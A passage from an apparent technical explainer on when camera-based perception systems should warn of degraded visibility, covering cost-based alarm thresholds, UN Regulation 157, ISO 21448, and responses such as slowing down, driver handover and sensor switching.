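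The study relied mainly on observation and interviews, so it doesn't show how many of the rejected images the software would have graded correctly. Some rejections were probably justified. But the strict quality standard caused far more disruption than its designers had expected, and calibrating it on photographs from the clinics could have revealed this beforehand.

The Thai clinics and the Tesla crashes lie at opposite ends of the same trade-off. Let q be the probability that the perception system will fail on an image, C_m the cost of failing to warn when it does, and C_f the cost of a needless warning. Warning costs less on average if

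q > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a missed warning is 99 times as harmful as a needless one, the system should warn whenever the probability of failure, q, exceeds 1%. If it is only three times as harmful, the threshold is 25%. Engineers need labelled results from the detector to apply this rule, because a representation-level score is not itself a probability of failure. Without those results, engineers who set a false alarm target such as 5% are implicitly guessing how harmful each kind of error is.

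### What regulations and standards ask

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-like roads without constant supervision. It came into force in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h. Manufacturers must declare how far ahead the car can detect other road users. The car must detect environmental conditions that shorten this range and compensate for them, for example by refusing to activate, handing control back to the driver or slowing down.

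When such a system asks the driver to take over, it normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car on its own. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 300 metres in that time. A visibility warning therefore has to come while the sensors can still support another ten seconds of driving, or the car has to slow down at once. The regulation allows an immediate stopping manoeuvre after a severe failure.

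The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no component is broken. A camera in fog is a typical case, because it works as designed but the design isn't adequate for fog. The standard calls such circumstances triggering conditions. Engineers have to search for them, assess the risk, change or restrict the function where necessary, and keep looking for unknown hazards after the product is on sale. The standard doesn't prescribe a monitor, a false alarm rate or a maximum delay, so a manufacturer has to justify its own choices.

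Regulation 157 doesn't apply to FSD in the United States, which has its own vehicle regulations, and FSD requires constant supervision in any case. In Europe, UN Regulation 171, on driver-assistance systems, is a closer match. According to Digital Trends, the Dutch vehicle authority gave FSD provisional approval in April 2026, with an EU-wide vote expected in December at the earliest.

The UN forum behind these regulations also scheduled a broader regulation on automated driving for 2026. On 30 July 2026, China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which drive a car themselves but only in limited conditions. The standard, which takes effect in July 2027, includes requirements for responding to hazards and interacting with the driver, and calls for third-party confirmatory tests.

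### Choosing a response

The right threshold depends on the response, because a needless slowdown, a needless takeover and a needless second photograph have different costs.

| Response | Works best if | Cost of a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | some visibility remains | lost time, risk from traffic behind |
| Hand over to the driver | the driver is alert and has several seconds | annoyance, less trust in later alarms |
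| Switch sensor or model | the alternative copes with the condition | worse detection if the alternative is weaker in clear air |
| Take the image again | the cause is brief or removable | a short delay |

Slowing down helps even when the exact problem is unknown, because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the detector more frames of the same stretch of road. A car that reacts after half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres only if it is travelling below about 65 km/h. With a one-second delay, the limit falls to about 59 km/h. If the monitor responds to fog only after the car has entered it at 108 km/h, the car needs well over 100 metres to stop.

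A driver who takes over may see the road better than the camera does, particularly when the problem is dirt on the lens or glare in the sensor. In dense fog the driver may see little more than the camera, but can choose a safer speed. Digital Trends warns that drivers become less vigilant when automation handles routine driving smoothly. Frequent false alarms would make this worse, because drivers would learn to dismiss them. When degradation is rare, most alarms are false even with a good monitor.

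Switching to another sensor works if that sensor doesn't fail under the same conditions. Radar, for example, penetrates fog much better than a camera, though it provides less detail about what an object is. NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras since Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, so it can't switch to radar. Switching models can help without new hardware. In *FogDrive*, detectors trained on a particular density of fog recovered essentially all the accuracy that the ordinary detector lost. To select the right detector, the monitor must identify the condition, so an alarm that reports only "degraded" isn't enough. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold in response to predicted behaviour is a milder adjustment, with the modest gains already described.

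Taking a second image is easy in a clinic, where the patient can sit still while the nurse adjusts the camera. Daftry and colleagues used a similar response with a drone, which moved sideways to get a better view. A car moving at speed can't retake a lost frame, but wipers, a lens-cleaning jet or a different exposure may improve the next one. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the vehicle can't clear by such means.

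A system can combine these responses and give each its own threshold. A car might clean its lens and slow slightly after a few suspicious frames, then ask the driver to take over only if the evidence keeps growing. In the CUSUM example, a first limit of 0.10 would trigger the mild response at frame 4, the second frame of fog, and the limit of 0.25 would trigger the takeover request at frame 7. The car would already be slowing when the driver received the request.
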